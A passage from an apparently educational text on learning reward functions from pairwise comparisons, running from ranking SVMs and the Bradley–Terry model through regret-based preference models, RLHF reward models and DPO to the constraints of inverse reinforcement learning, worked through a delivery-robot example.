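Requiring a gap of at least 1, rather than any positive gap, excludes no direction, because the weights can always be scaled up. For the comparisons D ≻ B and A ≻ D, the conditions are w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and −w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest solution is w = (3, −2). This matches the owner's true weights only by luck. An owner with weights (5, −4) would give the same two answers, and the learner would still return (3, −2).

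With D ≻ B as the only comparison, the same rule gives w = (½, ½). This reward favours driving on the carpet and sends the robot along route D. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier note that utility functions often must meet extra requirements, such as always rising or always falling with a certain attribute. If the designer requires w₂ ≤ 0, the shortest solution becomes (1, 0), which ignores the carpet and still sends the robot along D. The learner has not been told that A ≻ D, and no rule for choosing within the cone can substitute for that information.

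The argument for a large margin is statistical. Herbrich and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that a utility function will misorder a new pair after ordering all the training pairs correctly, and this limit falls as the margin grows. However, the proof assumes that the new items come from the same source as the training items, and a robot that maximises a learned reward will look for trajectories unlike those anyone has compared.

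Joachims's *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* applied the method to web search under the name ranking SVM. A support vector machine (SVM) is a standard method for separating two classes by the widest possible margin, and a ranking SVM is an ordinary SVM trained on the difference vectors. Joachims obtained the comparisons from clicks. A user who clicks on links 1, 3 and 7 supplies five comparisons: link 3 beats link 2, and link 7 beats links 2, 4, 5 and 6. After a couple of hundred training examples, the system ranked pages better than Google for a particular group of users.

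The weights that a ranking SVM finds are always a weighted sum of the difference vectors. For the robot,

(3, −2) = 8 × (1, 1) + 5 × (−1, −2).

The method therefore needs only the inner products of feature vectors. It can also learn non-linear rewards by replacing these products with a suitable function, called a kernel.

A prior lets the learner keep every reward function in the cone. The learner starts with a probability for each possible reward function, and Jeon and colleagues update it after each choice by multiplying it by the probability that someone with that reward function would have made the choice. If the answers contain no errors, this second probability is 1 or 0, so the update removes the reward functions outside the cone and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose w₂ = −1 and the learner initially considers all values of w₁ between 0 and 5 equally likely. After D ≻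 B, the range is 1 to 5 and the average is 3. After A ≻ D, the range is 1 to 2 and the average is 1.5.

The learner can use the remaining spread to choose a useful next comparison. After D ≻ B, there is a one-in-four chance that the owner prefers A to D, so asking about this pair is worthwhile, but asking about B and C is pointless. The estimate also depends on the prior. If the learner had considered all directions of w equally likely, instead of all values of w₁, the median of w₁ after the two answers would have been about 1.39 instead of 1.5.

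### Comparisons that conflict

People contradict themselves, and even consistent preferences may be too complex for a linear reward to fit. In either case, the feasible set is empty and the learner has to decide which comparisons to violate. The obvious aim is to violate as few as possible, but this is NP-hard for linear functions, as Joachims points out, just as it is for total orders.

The ranking SVM therefore solves an easier problem. It gives each comparison a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0, the amount by which the gap may fall short of 1, and minimises

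½‖w‖² + C(ξ₁ + … + ξ_N), where w·(φ(xᵢ) − φ(yᵢ)) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ.

A large C makes violations expensive, and a small C favours a wide margin. At the solution, each slack equals the hinge loss

max(0, 1 − gap),

where the gap is r(xᵢ) − r(yᵢ). The loss is zero for a gap of 1 or more, 0.5 for a gap of 0.5, and 2 if the wrong item is ahead by one point. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

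Suppose the owner says D ≻ B twice and B ≻ D once. Leaving the ‖w‖² term aside, the total hinge loss is 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 if D's reward is one point higher than B's, 3 if the rewards are equal, and 4 if B's is one point higher. Minimising the loss favours the majority answer here, but it need not do so when some pairs differ much more than others. Suppose a route E has ten parcels and ten metres of carpet, and the owner says B ≻ C three times and C ≻ E once. All four answers depend on w₁ + w₂, which is the reward of B. Three require it to be positive and one requires it to be negative. The total hinge loss is lowest when w₁ + w₂ = −0.1, which satisfies the one answer and violates the other three, because E's features differ from C's by ten times as much as B's do.

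Wirth and colleagues collect several other loss functions. One, from inverse reinforcement learning, adds 2 to the loss for each point by which the rejected item outscores the preferred one, and subtracts 1 for each point by which the preferred item leads. The loss keeps falling as the preferred item's lead grows, so the designer has to limit the size of the weights. Others are S-shaped and treat the person's answer as probabilistic, an approach the next section covers.

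The learner can also give the comparisons different weights and minimise the weighted disagreement

α₁L₁ + … + α_N L_N,

where Lᵢ is the loss on comparison i and αᵢ is its importance. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting users state how strongly they prefer one item to another. Wirth and colleagues would give the highest weights to comparisons between the best trajectories, because the policy should produce one of these, or to comparisons that involve dangerous trajectories if preventing accidents matters most. In 2017, they found that every existing algorithm for learning behaviour from preferences used equal weights. Many of these algorithms asked mainly about trajectories near the top, which has a similar effect.

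### Comparing actions, states and trajectories

So far, each route has been a single choice. When behaviour takes many steps, a person can compare actions, states or whole trajectories. Wirth and colleagues describe what each type of comparison requires of the person and the algorithm.

An action preference a ≻ₛ a′ compares two actions in the same state, based on either their immediate results or everything that follows. For example, a robot taking a parcel upstairs can wait for the lift or start up the stairs. Waiting achieves nothing at first but may get the parcel there sooner. Immediate preferences are hard to use because they don't show how to weigh a good action in one state against a bad one in another. Long-term preferences are easy for an algorithm to use, since it only has to take the preferred action in every state, but they require the person to foresee what will follow each action.

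A state preference s ≻ s′ has the same ambiguity. If it compares only the states themselves, it doesn't show whether one visit to an excellent state is better than several visits to a fairly good one. If it compares long-term outcomes, the person has to judge how well things can go from each state.

Trajectory preferences are the easiest for people to give because they can see the whole outcome, and they were the most common type in the algorithms that Wirth and colleagues surveyed. The two trajectories should start in the same state. If one robot starts beside the customer's door and another in the basement, a preference for the first may reflect its starting position rather than its behaviour. As of 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle pairs with different starting states.

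Trajectory preferences are also the most general type, because one can rewrite the other two as preferences between trajectories with a single step:

- a ≻ₛ a′ becomes (s, a) ≻ (s, a′).
- s ≻ s′ becomes (s, π*(s)) ≻ (s′, a′) for every action a′ available in s′, where π*(s) is the best action in s.

The function that has to satisfy the inequality depends on what the person judged. If she judged immediate results, it is the reward, so R(s, a) > R(s, a′). If she judged the long term, it is the optimal action value, so Q*(s, a) > Q*(s, a′), and her preference between states means that V*(s) > V*(s′). A learner that confuses reward with long-term value would infer from the lift example that the owner likes to see her robot waiting.

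### Assigning credit to single steps

A preference between long trajectories does not show which steps made the difference. This is the temporal credit assignment problem. Suppose one trajectory takes the tiled floor and leaves the parcel at the door, while the other takes the carpet and leaves it in the garden. If the owner prefers the first, then

r(tiles) + r(door) > r(carpet) + r(garden).

This would hold even if she liked the carpet route better, as long as she cared enough about the door. If both trajectories had taken the tiled floor, r(tiles) would have cancelled out, and the answer would have shown that r(door) > r(garden).

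Wirth and colleagues distinguish three kinds of utility function by how each handles this problem. A value-based utility scores states by their long-term prospects, as V* does, and leaves credit assignment to the person comparing them. It depends on a particular optimal policy, so it is hard to transfer to another setting.

A return-based utility avoids the question by scoring only whole trajectories. Wirth and colleagues describe how Kupcsik and colleagues (2015) used one to teach a robot arm to hand a bottle to someone who might be sitting, walking or running. The utility was a function of the robot controller's settings, and people compared handovers and sometimes also rated them from 1 to 10. Performance improved steadily and levelled off after about 80 policy updates. It is unclear how many comparisons this took or how close the result was to the best possible handover. The method probably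 suits only controllers with few settings.

A reward-based utility scores individual steps and adds up the scores. In the linear case, the features of a trajectory are the sum of the features of its steps, so one comparison still gives one linear inequality in w. The same weights apply to every step of every trajectory, so comparisons between different combinations of steps gradually separate their effects, which makes credit assignment possible. These algorithms generally set the discount factor to 1 so that people do not have to consider how much less a late mistake should count. A deep neural network can also compute the reward for each step, which is more flexible but needs many more comparisons.

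This third kind of utility works with standard reinforcement learning and is easier to transfer, but it assumes that a person's judgement of a trajectory is the sum of their judgements of its steps. Suppose the robot can mop the kitchen and then cross the carpet, or do these in the opposite order, returning to its base after each. The owner prefers the carpet first, because mopping leaves the wheels wet. If the state includes only the robot's position, both trajectories contain the same state–action pairs. With γ = 1, they therefore have the same return under every reward function, so none can fit her preference. The designer could solve this by adding the wetness of the wheels to the state, but would first have to realise that it matters.

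For this reason, Wirth and colleagues call the result a utility function rather than the person's reward function. The person may judge by something the states do not contain, and the learner's estimate of what she wants can change as more comparisons arrive. By their standard, the learned function should lead to the same optimal policy as the true reward, which many functions could do. Even a perfect fit to the comparisons does not guarantee that policy. They note that it is generally unclear how errors in the utility function relate to errors in the policy, because the policy depends on how the environment works and the utility function does not.

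### A policy, a preference model or a utility function

An algorithm can learn a policy, a preference model or a utility function from the comparisons, and Wirth and colleagues sort algorithms by which of these they learn.

To learn a policy directly, one can look for a policy that is more likely to produce the preferred trajectory of each pair than the other one. The probability of a trajectory under policy π is

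Pr(τ | π) = μ₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

A tiny difference in probability would satisfy this condition, so practical methods use a stronger one. In some, a policy counts as plausible if its trajectories resemble the preferred ones more than the rejected ones. This requires a measure of the distance between trajectories, which is hard to define when states have many dimensions. Others choose between two policies by having a person compare their trajectories. These methods need no distance measure, but every new pair of policies requires new comparisons, and the old ones can't be reused. Searching directly among policies also usually works only if they have fewer than about a hundred parameters.

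A preference model predicts which of two actions the person would prefer in a given state, as in the preference-based policy iteration of Fürnkranz and colleagues. Such a model is easy to train, but its predictions may form cycles, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of actions.

A utility function can score new trajectories without asking the person more questions, and the learner can reuse every old comparison when it revises the function. Eleven of the fifteen groups of algorithms in Wirth and colleagues' overview learn a utility function. The learner has to explore both the person's preferences and the environment, and it still needs reinforcement learning or planning to turn the utility function into behaviour. Planning requires an accurate model of the environment, since a planner can exploit small errors in the model, producing plans that fail on a real robot. Reinforcement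 learning can work without such a model but needs many trial runs. With either method, errors in the learned utility function carry over into the policy.

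## Comparisons that contain errors, and what people compare

The methods described so far either treat every comparison as correct or penalise violations of it, and neither models how errors arise. People lose concentration, interpret the same instructions differently from one day to the next, and struggle to choose between things they like about equally. A learner that models these errors can use how often a person prefers one item to another, as well as which one she prefers.

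### From noisy judgements to the Bradley–Terry model

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an item makes a slightly different impression on a person each time she judges it. Item x has a fixed score r(x), but she perceives r(x) + εₓ, where εₓ is a random error, and she prefers whichever item seems better at that moment:

P(x ≻ y) = P(r(x) + εₓ > r(y) + ε_y) = P(ε_y − εₓ < g), where g = r(x) − r(y).

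The probability depends only on the gap g and on how the errors are distributed. Thurstone assumed normal errors. If they are independent and have standard deviation s, their difference is also normal, with standard deviation s√2, so

P(x ≻ y) = Φ(g / (s√2)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

The other common choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−exp(−t)). Suppose εₓ takes the value t. Then x wins if ε_y is below t + g, which has probability exp(−exp(−t − g)). Averaging over all values of t, with the substitution z = exp(−t), gives

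P(x ≻ y) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−z(1 + exp(−g))) dz = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

The result is the logistic function σ(g), and the model is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. One can also write it as

P(x ≻ y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))).

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, treat both models as cases of a random utility model, in which the probability is some function F of the gap divided by a noise level. F has to satisfy F(t) = 1 − F(−t), so that swapping the items swaps the probabilities. For the delivery robot, the two models give almost the same numbers if the errors have the same overall spread:

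| Comparison | Gap in reward | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ D | 1 | 0.731 | 0.709 |
| A ≻ B | 2 | 0.881 | 0.865 |
| A ≻ C | 3 | 0.953 | 0.951 |

Doubling the weights from (3, −2) to (6, −4) changed nothing when answers were error-free, but here it raises P(A ≻ D) from 0.731 to 0.881, so the size of the weights describes how consistent the owner is. Adding the same number to every score still makes no difference, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

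For trajectories, the usual model puts returns in place of scores:

P(τ ≻ τ′) = σ(G(τ) − G(τ′)).

This assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards in it. Experiments with people have cast doubt on that assumption. Choices among more than two options require an extension, the Plackett–Luce model, which is important for demonstrations.

### Fitting a reward to noisy answers

If the errors are independent, the probability of all the answers together is the product of their separate probabilities. Maximum likelihood chooses the reward function that makes this product largest. In practice, the learner minimises the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

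L(r) = −Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ) − r(yᵢ)) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−(r(xᵢ) − r(yᵢ)))).

This is the loss of a standard method for binary classification, logistic regression. The input is a pair of items, the two classes are "the first is better" and "the second is better", and the classifier's score is the difference between the two rewards. With a linear reward, this difference is w·zᵢ, where zᵢ = φ(xᵢ) − φ(yᵢ) is the same difference vector that the ranking SVM uses. The gradient is

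∇L(w) = −Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) zᵢ,

where pᵢ = σ(w·zᵢ) is the probability that the current weights give to the person's actual answer. Each answer therefore pushes the weights along its difference vector, and the push is stronger the more surprising the answer is. For A ≻ D, the difference vector is (−1, −2). At w = (0, 0), the answer has probability 0.5 and the push is (−0.5, −1). At w = (3, −2), the probability is 0.731 and the push shrinks to about (−0.27, −0.54).

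Contradictory answers no longer need special treatment. If the owner says D ≻ B twice and B ≻ D once, the best fit gives D ≻ B a probability of 2/3, which corresponds to a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. Consistent answers are harder to handle because they may have no finite best fit. If D ≻ B and A ≻ D are the only data, the weights (30, −20) make them more probable than (3, −2) does, and (300, −200) makes them more probable still. Learners avoid this by limiting the length of w or adding a penalty for long weight vectors.

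In the earlier example of route E, the hinge-loss fit violated three answers of B ≻ C to satisfy a single C ≻ E. Maximum likelihood under this model does the same, with w₁ + w₂ at about −0.16, and the model gives a reason for it. If w₁ + w₂ were 1, E would score 10 and the owner would have had only a 1-in-22,000 chance of preferring C to it, whereas three mistakes between the similar routes B and C are plausible. This reasoning fails if she pressed the wrong button, since such a slip is as likely on an easy comparison as on a hard one. A designer can allow for slips by adding a small constant probability of a random answer to the model.

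### How accurate the fitted reward is

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove how fast the fitted weights ŵ approach the true weights w when the reward is linear in d known features. They assume that the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the features and weights are bounded. Leaving out a small regularisation term, the error after N comparisons is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

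‖ŵ − w‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²N)).

C is a constant. For fixed δ and γ, the error is of order √(d/N), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

The proof uses two facts about the loss. First, its gradient at the true weights is a sum of independent errors with mean zero, so it becomes small relative to N as answers accumulate. Second, the loss curves upwards around the true weights, which keeps its minimum close to them. Each comparison contributes p(1 − p) to the curvature, and γ is a lower bound on this term. The term is 0.25 when both options are equally likely to be chosen but only 0.045 when their rewards differ by 3, because an almost certain answer provides little information about the size of the gap. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as the largest possible reward gap grows.

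The subscript Σ matters as much as the rate. It stands for a way of measuring error that depends on which pairs the person compared:

‖v‖²_Σ = (1/N) Σᵢ (v·zᵢ)².

This is the average squared error in the predicted gap between the two items of a compared pair. Suppose the owner compares only D and B, thousands of times, and picks D in 73.1% of cases. The learner correctly infers that w₁ + w₂ = 1. The true weights (3, −2) satisfy this equation, but so do the weights (½, ½), which make the robot take route D. The distance between these two sets of weights is zero by this measure.

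In general, no method can improve on a squared error of order d/N, but Yao and colleagues show that the error can fall to order k log(d/k)/N if only k of the d features matter. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, this replaces the factor of 1,000 with about 46, ignoring constants. Reaching this rate exactly would require searching all possible sets of k features, which is usually infeasible. A standard penalty on the absolute size of the weights comes close under further assumptions about the data.

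The guarantee is weaker for non-linear rewards, such as those represented by neural networks. Zhu and colleagues show that the true reward still minimises the expected loss, but their error bound no longer shrinks to zero as the data grow.

### Why a greedy policy can still fail

A robot that maximises the fitted reward will seek out whatever the fit overrates. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four actions, two relevant features and true weights (−1, 0.1):

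| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The person compares a₁ with a₂ in all but one of the N comparisons, and a₂ with a₃ once. The many comparisons of a₁ and a₂ determine the second weight precisely, but the first weight depends on a single answer. With probability 0.27, she mistakenly prefers a₂ to a₃. The fit then typically makes the first weight positive, so a₁ and a₂ look like the best actions. A policy that is greedy in the fitted reward then loses at least one point compared with a₄. Further comparisons of a₁ and a₂ cannot correct the mistake, so the average loss stays above 0.1 for every N above 500. The error bound still holds, because it limits an average in which the misjudged pair counts for only 1/N.

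The proposed remedy is for the learner to choose a policy pessimistically. It considers all the weight vectors within the error bound, finds the lowest reward each policy could have under any of them, and chooses the policy whose lowest reward is highest. In the example, the first weight could be very negative, which rules out a₁ and a₂. The choice between a₃ and a₄ depends only on the second weight, and with enough data the learner chooses a₄. The loss of the pessimistic policy falls in proportion to 1/√N. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, each repeated 100 times, the fitted weights converged in the Σ-measure, but only the pessimistic policy improved as they did.

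Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the learner has to measure each action against a reference, such as the most common feature vector in the data. The guarantee also requires the comparisons to cover the difference between the best action and this reference. If a₁ had been excellent, a pessimistic learner with the same data would have missed it. When the learner can ask more questions, Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about pairs whose feature differences the earlier comparisons covered poorly.

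### Reward models for language models

The same likelihood trains the reward models used to adjust language models to human preferences. The prompt is the state s, and a complete response is the action a. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of the next word. Given a prompt and two responses, of which the rater preferred a to a′, training minimises

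−log σ(r(s, a) − r(s, a′)).

Yao and colleagues describe this step as exactly preference learning, with the language model supplying the features. The rater can also be another AI model. In InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, people ranked several responses to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward to these pairs converges to the right weights, though fitting the likelihood of the whole ranking uses large data sets more efficiently.

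In the next step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses with high scores. Zhu and colleagues connect their four-action example to an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which the true reward first rose and then fell as training pushed up the learned one. Developers usually counter this with a penalty for moving away from the original model, π_ref. The aim is then to maximise

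E[ r(s, a) − β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) ],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This keeps the model near responses like those that raters have seen, so Zhu and colleagues regard it as an approximate form of pessimism.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. It uses the fact that the policy maximising this objective has a known form:

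π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) + β log Z(s).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Substituting the rest into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives a loss that contains only the policy:

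−log σ( β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) − β log(π(a′ | s) / π_ref(a′ | s)) ).

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other. With β = 1, the implied probability of the rater's choice is 0.8. With β = 0.1, it is 0.53, so the loss keeps pushing the probabilities of the two responses further apart.

DPO needs no reinforcement learning, but it still assumes that a single reward for each response explains people's choices. That reward is the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become. The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other, so it can fall while both become less likely and responses that nobody has compared become more likely.

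### Do people compare returns?

Whether raters judge rewards or something broader hardly matters for a response to a single prompt, which is one step, but it matters a great deal for clips of longer behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot loses one point for each metre it drives until it reaches the customer's door, and it starts five metres away. In one clip, it drives two metres towards the door, and in the other, it drives two metres away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the return model predicts that people will choose between them at random, although most would surely prefer the first.

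Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a similar example to argue that people judge clips by regret. The regret of a step is the expected return that the agent gives up by not taking the best action, and the regret of a clip is the sum over its steps:

regret(τ) = Σₜ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Their model replaces the return with the negative of this sum:

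P(τ ≻ τ′) = σ(regret(τ′) − regret(τ)).

If chance plays no part and γ = 1, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

regret(τ) = V*(s₀) − G(τ) − V*(s_end).

Regret therefore includes the optimal value V* of the clip's first and last states, which the return omits. In the corridor, V* is minus the distance to the door. Driving towards the door has a regret of −5 + 2 + 3 = 0, and driving away has a regret of −5 + 2 + 7 = 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose the clip driving towards the door 98% of the time.

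The two models agree on complete trajectories that begin in the same state and involve no chance, so the probabilities for routes A to D hold under both. They differ when clips stop early and when outcomes depend on chance. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high return, but the purchase was a bad decision, and the regret model scores it as one.

Knox and colleagues also ask whether each model is identifiable, meaning that unlimited answers about every pair of clips determine a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The regret model is identifiable because a clip has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal. Any reward function that reproduces the preferences must rank the same clips highest, so it makes the same actions optimal.

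The return model can fail in three ways. The first concerns risk, where a correct order is not enough, as in the choice between route D and a gamble on A or C. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble pays either r or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking at r = 11 but not at r = 9, yet error-free answers are the same in both cases. (The frequency of errors would help here, since it depends on the size of the gaps.)

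The second failure occurs even when the comparisons contain errors. Adding a constant to the reward of every step changes the returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so it does not change any answer. But if the robot in the corridor earns +1 per metre instead of −1, its best policy is to avoid the door forever. This can happen whenever trajectories can end after different numbers of steps, and researchers often avoid it by making all trajectories equally long. Third, when clips contain a single step, the answers provide no information about the discount factor, even though the discount factor can change the best policy.

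These proofs show which kind of answer would be more useful, not which kind people give. Knox and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on a 10 × 10 grid, where a delivery van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller amounts for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. They taught people these rewards and then asked each of them to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing those who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured the average negative log-likelihood on answers held back from fitting:

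| Model | Average loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model fits better, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained. Stronger evidence against the return model comes from pairs with the same difference in return. In these pairs, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

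The regret model, which described people's answers better, also led to better reward functions when data were scarce. According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), it produced a nearly optimal policy more often than the return model did from sets of about 18 to 90 human preferences. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the return model, and without these its policy did worse than one that acted at random. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, and the learner has to estimate V* and Q* again each time it changes the reward function.

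### When the learner assumes the wrong model

Learning with the return model often works well in practice, which seems odd if people judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If the answers reflect regret but the learner assumes returns, the number it learns for each step approximates the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is the negative of that step's regret. The optimal advantage is zero for the best actions and negative for all others.

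Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The best attainable return from every state is zero, and the agent attains it by always taking an action with zero advantage, which is also optimal under the true reward. This holds for any discount factor. Reinforcement learning is then unnecessary, since the agent can take the action with the highest learned advantage in each state.

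Estimation errors can make the learned advantages for driving up and down a corridor add up to slightly more than zero, and the robot can then collect that surplus forever instead of making its delivery. An agent that picks the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, without adding up advantages over time, does not have this incentive. The advantage also transfers poorly to a changed environment, as value-based utilities generally do. If the lift breaks down, waiting for it becomes a bad action, although the owner's reward function has not changed.

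### Changing how people answer

Researchers can also try to make people's answers fit the preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this in a similar delivery game. They taught all participants the same rewards and tried to change only how people turned those rewards into preferences.

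The first experiment displayed each clip's return or regret next to it. This was a proof of concept, since calculating these numbers requires already knowing the reward function. Thirty-nine people saw returns, 43 saw regret and 42 saw neither. Both displays moved people's answers significantly towards the corresponding preference model and improved the reward functions learned from those answers.

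The second method was training. Ten people learned to calculate returns, ten learned to calculate regret, and ten had no training. Both kinds of training made people's answers fit the intended model better. Training in regret also improved the learned rewards, but training in returns made them worse, which the researchers attributed to the return model's identifiability problems. They nevertheless concluded that all the training improved reward learning, overlooking this result. When people trained in the delivery game then judged clips from a new spaceship game, only the training in returns still had a significant effect on their answers. Those trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people already fitted the regret model better than people trained in returns fitted the return model.

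The easiest method was to reword the question "Which path do you prefer?" One group of nine people read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another read "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The first wording moved answers towards returns by a small but significant amount. The second moved them towards regret, but the shift was smaller and not significant. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to draw attention to outcomes and future prospects instead moved answers significantly towards regret.

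The exact effects of training and wording are uncertain because the groups were small and the significance tests treat each person's many answers as separate observations. But the displays had clear effects in larger groups, which suggests that a person with a fixed reward function can answer differently depending on what the interface emphasises. If the likelihood does not account for how the question was presented, these differences will appear as differences in the inferred reward.

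### Preferences that form cycles

The Bradley–Terry model rules out systematic cycles of preference, whether the score is a return or negative regret. Odds multiply along a chain under the model, so if people prefer x to y at odds of 4 to 1, and y to z at 4 to 1, they must prefer x to z at 16 to 1.

Suppose instead that people's choices among the three boxes of Christmas ornaments form a noisy cycle, with box 1 chosen over box 2, box 2 over box 3, and box 3 over box 1, each 80% of the time. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every box the same score and predicts 50% for each pair. Its average loss is 0.69, the same as guessing, while a table of the three true probabilities would have a loss of 0.50. More data would not reduce the model's loss. The result is worse if nobody has compared boxes 1 and 3. The model then fits the other two pairs perfectly but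 predicts that 94% of people will choose box 1 over box 3, when 20% do.

One defence of a single reward function is that a feature may be missing. A cycle may arise because each pair draws attention to a different ball, and a better question might remove the cycle. A second defence is that the robot has to do something, and the fitted scores are a reasonable compromise. When the scores are unrestricted, the best fit predicts the same number of wins for each item as it actually had. If the data contain all pairs equally often, the scores therefore rank the items by total wins, the same Borda-like count used in ranking by pairwise comparison. But if some pairs are compared more often than others, the order can depend on which pairs the researchers asked about.

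### Answers pooled from people who disagree

Reward models usually learn from many people, who can disagree even when each is consistent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Buyl and colleagues in which raters had wide discretion in interpreting the principles they were applying, and their judgements often differed. If a learner treats such disagreement as noise, it estimates an average reward that may not match any one person's.

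The robot's manufacturer could run into this problem. Suppose a parcel is worth 1.5 metres of clean carpet to 60% of households and 5 metres to the other 40%. Everyone compares routes A and D and a new route F, which is D with an extra metre of carpet. The majority's order is A ≻ D ≻ F, and the minority's is D ≻ F ≻ A. If no household makes errors, the pooled shares are:

| Share preferring | to A | to D | to F | Total |
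|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| D | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| F | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

Route A beats every other route by a majority, but D has the highest total. A Bradley–Terry model with a free score for each route therefore ranks D first and predicts that 58% of households prefer D to A, although 60% prefer A. Without route F, which every household considers worse than D, the model would have ranked A first.

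A manufacturer who needs one default setting might accept this. D may be the better compromise, since the minority cares more about the second parcel, measured in metres of carpet. But the comparisons don't show whether a metre of carpet matters equally to both groups, so they can't establish whether D is better. The pooled score still ranks one option above the other, and the ranking depends on whether an inferior route is included.

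The most direct alternative is to learn a separate reward for each household or type of household, which is label ranking again. This works if the robot knows whom it is serving and has enough answers from similar people, but it doesn't determine what the robot should do when two people share it.

A more radical alternative is to learn only the probabilities P(x ≻ y), without scores. The learner then looks for a policy, possibly a random mixture, that people would prefer at least half the time when comparing it with any rival. A basic theorem of game theory guarantees that such a policy exists when the set of options is finite. This policy is route A for the households, and for the ornaments it is to choose each box with probability one third, which ties with every alternative. The method follows majority preferences and works even when they form cycles, but it doesn't account for how strongly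 people feel, and it produces no reward for standard reinforcement learning to maximise.

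## Inverse reinforcement learning as learning from implied comparisons

Most of the comparisons so far came from someone who looked at two options and picked one. A demonstrator doesn't report any such judgements, but the earliest algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning still fit a reward function to a list of comparisons. Each comparison is an inequality that requires the demonstrated behaviour to have a higher return than an alternative.

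### The constraints of Ng and Russell

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Suppose the learner knows the expert's policy π_E in every state, as well as the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and the reward R(s) depends only on the state. The expected return from state s under the expert's policy is then

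V_E(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π_E(s)) V_E(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. A policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in a single state would improve it. For every state s and every action a, therefore,

Σ P(s′ | s, π_E(s)) V_E(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_E(s′).

The reward R(s) drops out because it is the same whichever action the agent takes. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write all the inequalities at once with matrices. If r is the list of state rewards, and P_E and P_a contain the transition probabilities under the expert's policy and under action a, then V_E = (I − γP_E)⁻¹ r, and the condition becomes

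(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a.

Each row of this condition is a comparison between two actions in a state s. Taking the expert's action is at least as good as taking action a once, when the expert's policy is followed afterwards in both cases. The matrix (I − γP_E)⁻¹ contains the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. Every row therefore has the form w·z ≥ 0, where w is the vector of state rewards and z is a difference in expected discounted visits. Explicit comparisons produce half-spaces of the same form, but with a strict inequality.

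Suppose the delivery robot has only two places to be, the hall and the door, and can go to either at each step. The expert always sends it to the door, and γ = 0.9. Then V_E(door) = 10R(door) and V_E(hall) = R(hall) + 9R(door), and in both states the constraint reduces to

R(door) ≥ R(hall).

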